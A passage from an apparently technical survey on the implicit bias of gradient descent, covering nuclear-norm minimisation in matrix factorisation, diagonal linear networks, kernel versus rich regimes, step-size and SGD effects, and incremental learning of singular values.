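so z rises while the off-diagonal entry is between 0 and its target of 2. Fitting one entry moves another that the loss does not mention.

The symmetric form also covers products UVᵀ. Stacking U on top of V gives a single factor W, and WWᵀ is a positive semidefinite matrix with UVᵀ as its upper-right block. The measurements involve only this block and its transpose, and gradient descent on W is the same as gradient descent on U and V.

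### Experiments on planted matrices

Gunasekar and colleagues generated 50 × 50 positive semidefinite matrices, took random measurements of them and ran gradient descent on U until it converged. They tested three cases:

- a matrix of rank 2 with 300 measurements
- a matrix whose eigenvalues decay like 1/k^1.5, also with 300 measurements
- a matrix of rank 2 with only 25 measurements

A symmetric 50 × 50 matrix has 1,275 free entries, so the data left X underdetermined in all three cases. A positive semidefinite matrix of rank 2 has 99 degrees of freedom, so 25 measurements are too few to identify it even if one knows the rank.

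The experiments varied the number of columns of U up to 50, with initialisations of Frobenius norm 10⁻⁴ or 1 and either a fixed step size of 10⁻³ or a line search. With 300 measurements, gradient descent from the small initialisation recovered the planted matrix well, even when U had all 50 columns. The nuclear norm of the solution was almost the minimum when the initialisation and the steps were both small, but other settings did not always reach the minimum. With 25 measurements, recovery was impossible, but gradient descent still tended to find solutions of low nuclear norm.

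Gunasekar and colleagues also ran projected gradient descent on X, which keeps X positive semidefinite too. It fitted the data but recovered the planted matrix poorly, so positive semidefiniteness cannot explain the good reconstructions. They also ran gradient descent on U, starting from a point built from the singular vectors of that poor solution. It ended at another poor solution, so factorising X is not enough without a suitable starting point.

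Gunasekar and colleagues repeated the experiments on matrix completion, with the positions of the observed entries drawn uniformly or from a power law, and replaced gradient descent with a numerical solver for gradient flow. The trends were similar, but in some cases a visible gap remained between the solution's nuclear norm and the minimum. They wrote that the gap could have arisen because the initialisation was small but not infinitesimal, because of numerical error, or because the conjecture was too strong. Arora, Hu and colleagues later pointed out in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) that the gap appeared when there were too few measurements for reliable recovery.

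### A grid of small problems and a set of film ratings

Gunasekar and colleagues looked for exceptions among 3 × 3 completion problems. A symmetric 3 × 3 matrix has six distinct entries, so there are 15 ways to choose four of them to observe. For each choice, they gave the four observed entries every combination of ten evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, which made 150,000 problems, and discarded those with no positive semidefinite completion. Most runs that started at norm 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻³ ended close to the minimum nuclear norm, with deviations small enough to be numerical error. The pattern was weaker for runs that started at norm 1.

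They described this search as exhaustive, but the grid is fairly coarse. If its ten values include −1 and 1, none is closer to zero than 1/9, so no problem on the grid has observed entries of very different sizes.

The last experiment used MovieLens 100k, a dataset of about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. Gunasekar and colleagues held out ten ratings per user for testing. They trained factors U and V with 943 columns, using an initialisation of norm 10⁻³ and a step size of 10⁻², until the factors fitted the training ratings almost exactly.

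| Solution | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum nuclear norm | **8,391** | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on the factors | 8,876 | **0.263** |
| Gradient descent on X | 20,912 | 1.000 |

The test error of 1.000 is expected from gradient descent on X, because unobserved entries stay at zero. The model therefore predicts zero for every held-out rating, so its error relative to the size of the ratings is exactly 1.

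Gradient descent on the factors came within 6% of the minimum nuclear norm, but its test error was about 9% lower than that of the minimum-norm solution. A lower nuclear norm alone therefore does not explain its better rating predictions. One run on one dataset is not enough to identify the cause, and Gunasekar and colleagues presented the run as only a coarse approximation of gradient flow.

### The conjecture

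Fix a full-rank matrix X₀ and start the factorised flow at α²X₀, which means scaling the initial U by α. Let X∞(α) be the point that the flow converges to. The conjecture then reads:

If X̂ = lim X∞(α) as α → 0 exists and fits every measurement, then X̂ has the smallest nuclear norm of all positive semidefinite matrices that fit.

The conjecture concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. The initialisation must have full rank, so U needs at least n columns. The conjecture first takes the limit of infinite training time, then the limit as the initialisation shrinks to zero. In the reverse order, the flow would never leave X = 0.

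The condition that X̂ fits the data usually holds. According to earlier results that Gunasekar and colleagues cite, gradient flow converges to a local minimum from almost every starting point, and when U has n columns, every local minimum is global. The conjecture assumes nothing about the measurements except that they are symmetric and linearly independent. They need not be random, and there need not be a low-rank matrix to recover.

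For products UVᵀ, a full-rank initialisation of the stacked problem requires U and V each to have as many columns as the matrix has rows and columns combined. On MovieLens this would be 2,625 columns, but the run used 943, so the conjecture as stated does not quite cover it.

### Proof for one measurement

Since X is positive semidefinite, its nuclear norm is its trace, the sum of its eigenvalues. Suppose there is one measurement matrix A, with largest eigenvalue λ, and a target y > 0. Then ⟨A, X⟩ ≤ λ·tr X, so every solution has a trace of at least y/λ. A solution attains this minimum only if its column space is spanned by eigenvectors of A with eigenvalue λ.

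The flow is now dX/dt = −r(AX + XA), where r is a single number. Its solution is

X(t) = exp(sA)·X(0)·exp(sA), where s is minus the integral of r up to time t.

From X(0) = α²I, the eigenvalue of X along an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue a is α²exp(2sa). As α shrinks, s must grow without bound for X to fit y. When the eigenvalue of X along the top eigenvectors of A, where a = λ, reaches 1, its eigenvalue along an eigenvector with a < λ is only α^(2(1 − a/λ)), which tends to zero with α. The limit is therefore nonzero only along the top eigenvectors, so it has the smallest trace.

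For example, let y = 1 and let A have rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). Then A has eigenvalues 1 along (1, −1) and 2 along (1, 1). If X has eigenvalues p and q in these directions, it fits the data when p + 2q = 1, the same equation as in the earlier regression problem with x = [1, 2] and y = 1.

| Method | p | q | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on X, from zero | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | **0.447** |
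| Factorised flow, from U = 0.1·I | 0.068 | 0.466 | 0.534 | 0.471 |
| Factorised flow, from U = 0.01·I | 0.007 | 0.496 | 0.504 | 0.497 |
| Limit of the factorised flow | 0 | 0.500 | **0.500** | 0.500 |

The factorised flow reaches the point that coordinate descent reached in the regression problem, but only as the start shrinks to zero. (When every measurement matrix is diagonal, the factorised problem reduces to regression on squared parameters and the nuclear norm to the ℓ₁ norm.)

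### Proof for commuting measurements

Suppose there are several measurements and AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ for every pair. The exponential form still solves the flow:

X(t) = exp(S)·X(0)·exp(S), with S = Σᵢ sᵢAᵢ,

where sᵢ is minus the integral of the error rᵢ. To check this, note that dS/dt = −R. Since R commutes with S, the derivative of exp(S) is −R·exp(S), and the product rule gives back dX/dt = −(RX + XR).

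The optimality conditions for the smallest trace ask for numbers νᵢ such that the matrix N = Σᵢ νᵢAᵢ has no eigenvalue above 1 and satisfies NX̂ = X̂. These conditions are sufficient because, for any positive semidefinite X that fits the data,

Σᵢ νᵢyᵢ = ⟨N, X⟩ ≤ tr X,

with equality for X̂. So no solution has a smaller trace than X̂.

Gunasekar and colleagues obtain N from the path itself. Commuting symmetric matrices share a set of eigenvectors. Starting from U = αI, let σₖ be the eigenvalue of S along the k-th shared eigenvector at the end of training, and let β = log(1/α). The corresponding eigenvalue of X∞(α) is

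α²·exp(2σₖ) = exp(2β(σₖ/β − 1)).

Let N = S/β, which has eigenvalues σₖ/β. As α → 0, β grows without bound. If the corresponding eigenvalue of X converges to a positive number, σₖ/β must tend to 1. If it converges to zero, the exponent must become negative, so σₖ/β is eventually below 1. Therefore, in the limit, N has no eigenvalue above 1 and has eigenvalue 1 wherever X̂ has a non-zero eigenvalue, as the optimality conditions require.

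The proof uses only the form exp(S)·X(0)·exp(S), not the values of the errors rᵢ, so the result still holds if each infinitesimal step uses only some of the measurements. But the matrices of this form make up a curved set, and finite steps and momentum take X off it, just as finite steps took natural gradient descent off the mirror descent path.

The theorem covers the start U = αI and assumes that the flow reaches a solution. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) later proved convergence from a fixed start for a class of quadratic parametrisations that includes this one. Arora and colleagues proved the same nuclear-norm result for UVᵀ with both factors started at αI, and for products of three or more matrices. This extension makes the theorem weaker evidence for the general conjecture. In the commuting case, the theorem predicts the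 minimum nuclear norm at every depth, but in Arora and colleagues' completion experiments with few observed entries, deeper products gave different and more accurate solutions.

### Why the proof fails without commutation

Few practical problems have commuting measurements. At most n linearly independent symmetric n × n matrices can commute with one another, so the theorem could cover at most 50 of the 300 measurements in the experiments above. In matrix completion, two observed entries commute only if they have no row or column index in common. The entries 1 and 2 in the first row of the small completion problem therefore do not commute. The theorem would apply to MovieLens only if each user had rated at most one film and each film had at most one rating.

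Over a short time ε, the flow multiplies X on both sides by exp(−εR). A whole run is a product of such factors, with R changing over time. If the measurements commute, the product equals exp(S), and only the totals sᵢ matter. Otherwise the order of the factors also matters. For example, moving by ε along A₁, then A₂, then −A₁, then −A₂ leaves both totals unchanged but changes U by about ε²(A₁A₂ − A₂A₁)U, up to sign. The totals then no longer determine X, so one cannot obtain the matrix N from them.

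Repeating such loops about 1/ε² times produces a change that does not shrink with ε. Gunasekar and colleagues note that, for two typical measurement matrices, combinations of these loops can move X towards any positive semidefinite matrix if the errors can be chosen freely. A proof for the general case would therefore have to use the errors that actually occur during training.

They had reason to hope that such a proof existed, because steering X in this way requires errors that oscillate extremely fast, whereas the errors in gradient flow change smoothly. They expected the effect of ordering to become negligible as the initialisation shrank to zero, and their simulations were consistent with this.

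One might also look for a potential that turns the flow of X into mirror descent, since the limit would then follow from the theorem on Bregman divergences. Li and colleagues proved that no potential does this in general: for some starts and some losses that change over time, the flow of UUᵀ is not a mirror flow. This closes off a route to a proof without refuting the conjecture. (For random-like measurements that satisfy a restricted isometry property, others did prove low-rank recovery.)

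### Classification with the exponential loss

With squared loss, even the commuting theorem describes a limit that no run reaches, because steps are finite and training cannot start at the saddle point X = 0. Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) asked whether classification would be less sensitive to step size and initialisation, as it was for steepest descent. Let each example be a symmetric matrix Aₙ with a label yₙ of +1 or −1, and let the loss be Σₙ exp(−yₙ⟨Aₙ, UUᵀ⟩).

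Their Theorem 7 covers gradient descent on U from any full-rank start, with any sequence of finite step sizes, for almost all datasets that some positive semidefinite matrix separates. It makes three assumptions about the run: the loss tends to zero, U converges in direction, and the gradient with respect to X converges in direction. The limit direction of U is then proportional to a first-order stationary point of the problem

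minimise ‖U‖² (Frobenius) subject to yₙ⟨Aₙ, UUᵀ⟩ ≥ 1 for every n.

Since ‖U‖² is the trace of UUᵀ, it equals the nuclear norm of X. The global minima of this problem are therefore the classifiers with the largest margin relative to their nuclear norm.

The proof uses only the late part of the run. Let Z be the negative gradient with respect to X. Up to a constant factor, each step adds ηZU to U. Once Z and U have nearly settled on directions Z̄ and Ū, every step adds approximately a positive multiple of Z̄Ū. As with steepest descent, these steps eventually outweigh the initial value of U and the early steps, so Ū must be proportional to Z̄Ū. Z̄ is again a non-negative combination of the examples closest to the decision boundary. These two facts are the first-order conditions of the margin problem.

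This also explains why commutation is no longer necessary. Late in training, all the updates multiply U by nearly the same matrix, up to scale, so their order hardly matters. Squared loss has no such phase because X converges to a finite point.

### What the classification theorem leaves open

A first-order stationary point need not have the largest margin. If the matrix A from the one-measurement example is the only training example and has a positive label, the best solution has eigenvalue 0.5 along (1, 1) and a nuclear norm of 0.5. The matrix with eigenvalue 1 along (1, −1) is also stationary, although its nuclear norm is twice as large. Gradient descent reaches it if every column of the initial U is a multiple of (1, −1). A full-rank start rules this out, but the proof of Theorem 7 does not use the full-rank condition, so it does not exclude such points. Gunasekar and colleagues note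 that every second-order stationary point is a global minimum, and they expected the stronger result to hold.

Later work removed some of the assumptions about convergence. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that under gradient flow the weights of a homogeneous network converge in direction once it classifies every training example correctly. (A network is homogeneous if scaling all its weights by c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c, which for UUᵀ is c².) *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) shows that, for the same kind of network, every limit direction of gradient flow satisfies the first-order conditions of the corresponding margin problem, and that the same holds for gradient descent under further assumptions. This result does not guarantee global optimality either, since the margin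 problem may not be convex.

The global result holds in one special case. According to *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024), gradient flow on the key and query matrices of a one-layer attention model converges in direction to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm under margin constraints. The result requires both matrices to be diagonal and the data to satisfy further assumptions.

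In the single-example problem above, the starting point does not affect the limit, but it can matter for a very long time. The largest possible ratio of score to nuclear norm in this problem is 2, and gradient descent on X from zero has a ratio of 1.67 throughout. For the factorised flow, the ratio depends on the starting point as follows.

| Loss | From U = I | From U = 0.1·I |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.62 | 1.95 |
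| 10⁻⁸ | 1.74 | 1.97 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1.91 | 1.99 |

Even at a loss of 10⁻⁸, the classifier trained from the larger initialisation is still closer to the one that gradient descent on X finds than to the maximum-margin classifier. Training from a small initialisation gets close to the nuclear-norm solution long before the asymptotic theorem applies.

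## How parameterisation and initialisation scale set the implicit regulariser

Gradient flow on a factorised matrix gets close to the minimum nuclear norm only when it starts near zero. If all the matrices are diagonal, the problem reduces to regression on squared weights, and one can work out which solution the flow reaches from any starting scale.

### Squared weights

Suppose each weight of a linear model is a square, wᵢ = uᵢ², and gradient flow trains u. Write gᵢ for ∂L/∂wᵢ. By the chain rule, duᵢ/dt = −2uᵢgᵢ, and since dwᵢ/dt = 2uᵢ·duᵢ/dt,

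dwᵢ/dt = −4wᵢgᵢ, or equivalently d(log wᵢ)/dt = −4gᵢ.

The logarithm is the link function of the entropy potential, so w follows the mirror flow of that potential at four times the speed. The speed does not affect the path, so the flow ends at the solution with the smallest entropy divergence from its starting point.

For x = [1, 2] and y = 1, let both weights start at α. The change in log w is a multiple of (1, 2), so w₂ = w₁²/α. Substituting this into w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 gives

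w₁ = (α/4)·(√(1 + 8/α) − 1).

This formula gives the earlier end points, (0.5, 0.25) for α = 1 and about (0.007, 0.496) for α = 0.0001. As α goes to zero, w₁ shrinks like √(α/2), so the end point approaches the minimum-ℓ₁ solution (0, 0.5).

A very large α has the opposite effect. The initial prediction, 3α, is far too high, and the flow shrinks w₂ faster than w₁. It ends near (1, 0), the non-negative solution with the largest ℓ₁ norm.

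### Weights of either sign

Squares cannot be negative, so Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, study w = u² − v², with the squares taken entry by entry. This model is equivalent to a diagonal linear network, a two-layer linear network whose first weight matrix is diagonal. They start u and v at the same values, so w starts at zero whatever the scale. From here on, α is the starting value of every uᵢ² and vᵢ². (Several papers use α for the starting value of u and v themselves.)

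Under gradient flow, log uᵢ changes at the rate −2gᵢ and log vᵢ at the rate +2gᵢ. The product uᵢvᵢ therefore stays at α, while log(uᵢ/vᵢ) = −4∫gᵢdt. Since wᵢ = α(uᵢ/vᵢ − vᵢ/uᵢ), which is 2α·sinh(log(uᵢ/vᵢ)),

arcsinh(wᵢ/2α) = −4∫gᵢdt.

This is again a mirror flow, now with arcsinh(w/2α) as its link function. Integrating the link function gives the potential, known as the hyperbolic entropy:

Q_α(w) = Σᵢ [wᵢ·arcsinh(wᵢ/2α) − √(wᵢ² + 4α²) + 2α].

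If the flow reaches zero loss, it ends at the solution with the smallest Q_α. When α is much smaller than the weights, Q_α is approximately log(1/α)·‖w‖₁. When α is much larger, Q_α is approximately ‖w‖²/(4α), so its minimiser is close to the minimum-ℓ₂ solution.

| Starting value α | End point for w = u² | End point for w = u² − v² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | (0.981, 0.010) | (0.200, 0.400) |
| 1 | (0.500, 0.250) | (0.199, 0.400) |
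| 0.1 | (0.200, 0.400) | (0.163, 0.419) |
| 0.01 | (0.068, 0.466) | (0.067, 0.467) |
| 0.0001 | (0.007, 0.496) | (0.007, 0.496) |

The two models agree when α is small, because v then becomes negligible wherever the weight is positive. (It is a coincidence that the squared model passes through the minimum-ℓ₂ solution at α = 0.1.)

### The kernel and rich regimes

The speed of each weight shows why the norm changes. Since uᵢvᵢ = α, the sum uᵢ² + vᵢ² equals √(wᵢ² + 4α²), and

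dwᵢ/dt = −4√(wᵢ² + 4α²)·gᵢ.

If α is much larger than the final weights, the square root stays close to 2α. All weights then respond equally to the gradient, as in ordinary gradient descent. The parameters u and v barely change relative to their size, so the model is almost linear in them. This is the kernel regime, also called lazy training. A neural network in this regime behaves like regression with a kernel (a measure of similarity between inputs) that is fixed at initialisation.

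In the rich regime, where α is much smaller than the final weights, each weight changes at a rate proportional to its size once it has outgrown α, so larger weights grow faster. No kernel method can reproduce this regime's bias towards small ℓ₁ norms, because kernel methods minimise norms that come from an inner product.

The regime affects how much data the model needs. If the true model has r non-zero weights out of d, the minimum-ℓ₁ solution predicts well with on the order of r·log d random examples, whereas the minimum-ℓ₂ solution needs on the order of d. However, the point u = v = 0 is a saddle, so a smaller initialisation makes training slower to start. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest α that still gives good predictions. In their simulations, this α was extremely small when there were barely enough examples for ℓ₁ recovery, and much larger with slightly more examples.

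### How small the start must be

The squared model approaches the ℓ₁ limit easily in the example x = [1, 2] because the second feature is twice as large as the first. With x = [1, 1.1], the minimum-ℓ₁ solution is (0, 0.909), but the squared model started from α = 0.0001 ends at about (0.291, 0.645). Here w₁ shrinks only like α^(1/11), so reducing it to 0.01 requires α to be about 3 × 10⁻²².

Woodworth and colleagues prove that a polynomially large initialisation scale α is enough to approximate the minimum-ℓ₂ solution, but approximating the minimum-ℓ₁ solution can require an exponentially small α. They suggest this is why it has been difficult to reach the small-initialisation limit in matrix factorisation experiments.

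With greater depth, α need not be nearly as small to approach the minimum-ℓ₁ solution. If the weights are cubes, w = u³, the same problem with the same α = 0.0001 gives about (0.041, 0.872), and reducing α to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ brings w₁ down to 0.01. For w = uᴰ − vᴰ with any depth D of at least 3, Woodworth and colleagues found that the limits of small and large α are still the minimum-ℓ₁ and minimum-ℓ₂ solutions, but a polynomially small α is enough to approach the minimum-ℓ₁ solution. An explicit penalty on the size of the factors, by contrast, amounts to penalising Σ|wᵢ|^(2/D), which changes with depth.

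Distance from the initialisation in parameter space does not explain which zero-loss solution gradient flow reaches. Woodworth and colleagues calculated the regulariser that would result if gradient flow found the zero-loss parameters (u, v) nearest to the start. This regulariser has the same two limits as Q_α but is a different function, and it approaches the ℓ₁ norm at polynomially small α even at depth two.

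The relative sizes of the starting values can matter too. If the values all shrink in fixed proportion, their ratios have no effect in the limit. But if they shrink at different rates, the potential approaches a weighted norm, Σᵢ log(1/αᵢ)·|wᵢ| (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023, *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*). For x = [1, 2], suppose w₁ starts at α and w₂ at α³ in the squared model. A unit of w₂ then adds three times as much to the norm as a unit of w₁ but only twice as much to the prediction, so the end point tends to (1, 0).

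Width matters for a product UVᵀ. If U and V have k columns and random initial entries of variance s², the entries of UVᵀ start with magnitude about s²√k, because terms of opposite sign partly cancel. The squared lengths of the rows of U and V are about s²k, and these determine how fast the product changes. A very wide factorisation can therefore be in the kernel regime even if its product starts near zero. For commuting measurements and infinite width, Woodworth and colleagues prove that the flow minimises Q_α of the singular values, with α equal to half the limit of s²k. They found a similar transition in matrix completion experiments, where the measurements do not commute.

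### When a reparameterised flow is a mirror flow

As with commuting measurements, the final weights in the diagonal model depend only on the totals ∫gᵢdt, not on the order in which the gradients arrive. Li and colleagues, in their work on reparametrised models, generalise this property. Let w = G(θ) be a smooth parametrisation. It is commuting if, for every pair i and j, moving θ along ∇Gᵢ and then along ∇Gⱼ leads to the same point as moving in the reverse order. In terms of derivatives, this means

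∇²Gⱼ·∇Gᵢ = ∇²Gᵢ·∇Gⱼ at every θ.

If the parameterisation G is commuting and the gradients ∇Gᵢ are linearly independent, then under a mild technical condition gradient flow on θ is a mirror flow on w. The potential depends on the starting point and on G, but not on the loss. Conversely, every mirror flow is gradient flow under some commuting parameterisation.

The diagonal model is commuting because each weight has its own parameters, so both sides of the equation are zero. A quadratic parameterisation, Gᵢ = ½θᵀAᵢθ, is commuting exactly when the matrices Aᵢ commute.

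For X = UUᵀ, the outputs are the entries of X, and they share parameters. For example, X₁₁ and X₁₂ both depend on the first row of U. A short loop of moves along ∇X₁₁ and ∇X₁₂ therefore changes U, as it did for measurements that do not commute. Combining such loops with further moves along ∇X₁₁ gives a longer loop that changes X₁₂ itself. The gradient totals are all zero over this longer loop, so a mirror flow would end where it started.

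A mirror flow does not strictly require commuting, since a loop might change θ without changing w. But the longer loop changes w, so matrix factorisation violates the weaker condition too. The diagonal entries of X commute with one another because each depends on a different row of U, which is why the nuclear-norm theorem for commuting measurements still holds.

### Mirror descent on the matrix itself

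One can avoid the problem by running mirror descent on X directly. Wu and Rebeschini (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Sensing via Mirror Descent*, apply the hyperbolic entropy to the singular values σᵢ of X:

Φ_β(X) = Σᵢ [σᵢ·arcsinh(σᵢ/β) − √(σᵢ² + β²)].

With a small enough fixed step size, mirror descent from zero provably converges to the solution with the smallest Φ_β. This requires only that some matrix fits all the measurements, which need not commute. The parameter β takes the place of the initialisation scale. Φ_β favours a small nuclear norm when β is small and a small Frobenius norm when β is large. For example, if a matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, z) and z is missing, the recovered z is close to 1 for very small β and close to 0 for very large β.

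For positive semidefinite matrices, they use the entropy of the eigenvalues λᵢ instead and start at αI. The limit then minimises

Σᵢ [(log(1/α) − 1)·λᵢ + λᵢ·log λᵢ].

As α shrinks, this becomes nuclear-norm minimisation. As α grows, the first coefficient becomes negative and the method favours a large nuclear norm, just as the squared model favoured (1, 0).

With small β or α, mirror descent therefore recovers low-rank matrices whenever nuclear-norm minimisation does. For an n × n′ matrix of rank r whose content is not concentrated in a few entries, r(n + n′) random entries are enough for recovery, up to constants and logarithmic factors. However, each step has to compute singular values or eigenvalues, which gradient descent on factors avoids.

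If the measurements are symmetric and commute, gradient descent on the factors is a first-order approximation to this mirror descent. Wu and Rebeschini also compared the two methods on measurements that do not commute. They gave nearly the same solutions when there were enough measurements for nuclear-norm minimisation to recover the planted matrix. With fewer measurements, gradient descent found matrices with a lower effective rank (a continuous measure of how many singular values matter) but a higher nuclear norm than mirror descent did, so the potential describes the factorised method well only when data are plentiful.

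### Finite steps and gradient noise

For w = u² − v², a step of size η multiplies uᵢ by 1 − 2ηgᵢ and vᵢ by 1 + 2ηgᵢ. It therefore multiplies the product uᵢvᵢ, which gradient flow keeps at α, by 1 − 4η²gᵢ². Unless the steps are very large, each one shrinks the product, so training behaves as if it had started from a smaller α. Even and colleagues prove that if full-batch or mini-batch gradient descent converges to zero loss, its limit minimises the hyperbolic entropy with the final products in place of α, up to a usually small correction.

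The effect is stronger with mini-batches, because individual examples can have large gradients even when the average gradient is small. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, had already analysed a continuous model of stochastic gradient descent. In their formula, the logarithm of the effective α falls in proportion to the step size and to the integral of the training loss over time, so a slower decrease in the loss leads to a smaller effective α and a sparser solution.

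Pesme and colleagues tested the formula on a problem with 40 examples, 100 features and 5 non-zero true weights. After a run of stochastic gradient descent, they calculated the effective start from its losses and ran full-batch gradient descent from there. Both runs converged to the same point. They also found that adding random noise to the labels makes solutions sparser, although too much noise can prevent convergence.

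A smaller effective α does not always help, because it can shrink unevenly across features. In experiments by Even and colleagues with Gaussian inputs, 20 examples, 30 features and 3 non-zero true weights, larger steps improved the test loss of stochastic gradient descent but worsened that of full-batch gradient descent. Early in training, the full-batch gradient is largest for the features that the true model uses. Their effective starting values therefore shrink most, and the weighted ℓ₁ norm puts its largest penalties on the weights that should be non-zero. The squared gradients of single examples are on average similar for all features, so stochastic gradient descent shrinks the starting values evenly. The difference between the two methods was greatest just below the step size at which training diverges, where the loss oscillates and falls slowly.

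Large full-batch steps do the same harm in the small regression problem. With half the squared error as the loss and α = 0.01, gradient flow ends at (0.067, 0.467), while gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 ends at about (0.085, 0.457), farther from the sparse solution. Because the gradient for w₂ is larger, u₂v₂ shrinks by a factor of about 11 and u₁v₁ by a factor of only 1.6.

For data that are not centred at zero, larger full-batch steps can instead be beneficial. Nacson and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks*, show that they can move training from the kernel regime to the rich regime, even where gradient flow would stay in the kernel regime. Their argument uses stability: gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/η. For a single example, the curvature at a solution is 4Σᵢxᵢ²(uᵢ² + vᵢ²), which is at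 least 4Σᵢxᵢ²|wᵢ|. A stable solution must therefore satisfy

Σᵢ xᵢ²|wᵢ| ≤ 1/(2η),

which is a bound on a weighted ℓ₁ norm. Nacson and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for larger datasets and show that it leads to good predictions in a sparse regression problem. The argument describes the solutions at which gradient descent can settle, but does not prove that it converges to one.

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, prove convergence for every depth of two or more, for both full-batch and stochastic gradient descent. They write each step as a mirror descent step plus an error of order η², where η is the step size. The iterates converge to the limit that gradient flow would reach from a slightly different initialisation, and the bound on the difference between the two initialisations shrinks in proportion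 to the largest step size. Their condition on the step size is much milder than that of an earlier proof for deeper networks, which needed exponentially small steps. Their experiments suggest that even this milder condition is stricter than necessary.

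## Why gradient descent learns singular values one after another

When measurements do not commute, no potential describes the factorised flow in general, but we can still track the singular values of the matrix during training. If training starts near zero, they grow one after another, largest first. The learned matrix is almost exactly rank one for a while, then rank two, and so on until it fits the data.

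### Power iteration near zero

Take X = UUᵀ again, with the flow dU/dt = −RU, where R is the gradient of the loss with respect to X. While X is tiny, R stays close to its value at X = 0. If Q is −R at that point, then approximately

dU/dt = QU, so U(t) = exp(tQ)·U(0).

The part of U along an eigenvector of Q with eigenvalue μ grows like exp(μt). In their work on the nuclear-norm conjecture, Li and colleagues compare this to power iteration, which finds the top eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. If the largest eigenvalue μ₁ is positive and exceeds the second, μ₂, the top direction outgrows all others exponentially. X then becomes nearly rank one, as long as the starting point has some component in that direction. A smaller starting point gives the top direction more time to dominate before X is large enough to change R.

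In the completion problem with rows (1, 2) and (2, z), Q has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). Its off-diagonal entries are 1 rather than 2 because the off-diagonal measurement splits its weight between them. The eigenvalues of Q are 1.62 and −0.62, and X first grows along (1.62, 1), the eigenvector for the positive one. X stays nearly rank one as it grows, and its direction turns towards (1, 2), where it fits the data with z = 4.

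### A fully observed target

The later phases are easiest to see if every entry of the target X\* is known. There is then only one solution, and the question is which path leads to it. With the loss ½‖X − X\*‖² in the Frobenius norm, R is X − X\*. From X = αI, X keeps the eigenvectors of X\*, and each eigenvalue σ of X has its own equation, where μ is the corresponding eigenvalue of X\*:

dσ/dt = 2σ(μ − σ), with solution σ(t) = μ/(1 + (μ/α − 1)·exp(−2μt)).

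This is a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off at μ. It reaches half its final size at t = log(μ/α − 1)/(2μ). For eigenvalues 4 and 1 and α = 10⁻⁶, these times are about 1.9 and 6.9.

| Time | First eigenvalue (target 4) | Second eigenvalue (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 8.50 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.49 |
| 1.9 | 2.00 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.50 |
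| 4 | 4.00 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 6.9 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 0.998 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Gradient flow on X itself would give dσ/dt = μ − σ, and both eigenvalues would reach half their final values at the same time, t ≈ 0.69. The factorisation separates these times because it makes each eigenvalue grow in proportion to its own size.

A smaller α delays each rise but does not change how long it takes. With α = 10⁻¹², the two singular values reach half their final size at times 3.6 and 13.8, so the rank-one phase lasts about twice as long.

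These formulas need a start that shares the target's eigenvectors. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, solved the equation for every invertible start, including those whose directions have to line up with the target first. If the target's eigenvalues μₖ are distinct, X stays within ε of the best rank-k approximation, in spectral norm, between the times

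log(C/α)/(2μₖ) and log(c/α)/(2μₖ₊₁),

where c and C depend on ε, the target and the shape of the start. For the start αI, c = ε and C = μ₁²/ε. In the example, X is therefore within 0.01 of the best rank-one matrix from t = 2.65 to t = 4.61.

The interval is empty if α is too large, and close eigenvalues require a far smaller α. At the same accuracy of 0.01, the theorem requires α below about 2 × 10⁻⁴ for eigenvalues 4 and 1, but below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ for eigenvalues 4 and 3. Equal eigenvalues grow together from the initialisation αI, however small α is.

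### Saddle points

The loss in the table stays near 8.5, then near 0.5, because X passes close to points where the gradient vanishes. At X = diag(4, 0), for example, R is diag(0, −1) and the second row of U is zero, so RU = 0. The flow would stay there if it reached this point exactly. But any small component in the second direction lowers the loss and grows exponentially, so this point is a saddle, as is X = 0.

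Li and colleagues prove that for a convex loss in X and a square U, every stationary point other than a global minimum is a strict saddle, meaning that it has a direction of negative curvature. Gradient flow can stay near one for a time of order log(1/α), but from almost every starting point it eventually leaves. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, reports similarly that for products of any number of matrices under squared loss, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle.

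*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) conjectures that training from a vanishingly small initialisation visits a sequence of saddles of increasing rank. It contrasts this with the kernel regime, where the random initialisation of a wide network is close to a global minimum and far from any saddle.

According to *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows* (2026), the mirror flow of the matrix entropy also raises the rank in steps when it starts near zero. It can differ from gradient flow on U in the saddles it passes, the order in which eigenvalues rise and the time between rises.

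### Balance between the factors

For a product X = UVᵀ, the flow is dU/dt = −RV and dV/dt = −RᵀU. By the product rule, UᵀU and VᵀV both change at the rate −(UᵀRV + VᵀRᵀU), so their difference

UᵀU − VᵀV

stays constant throughout training. The factors are balanced if this difference is zero.

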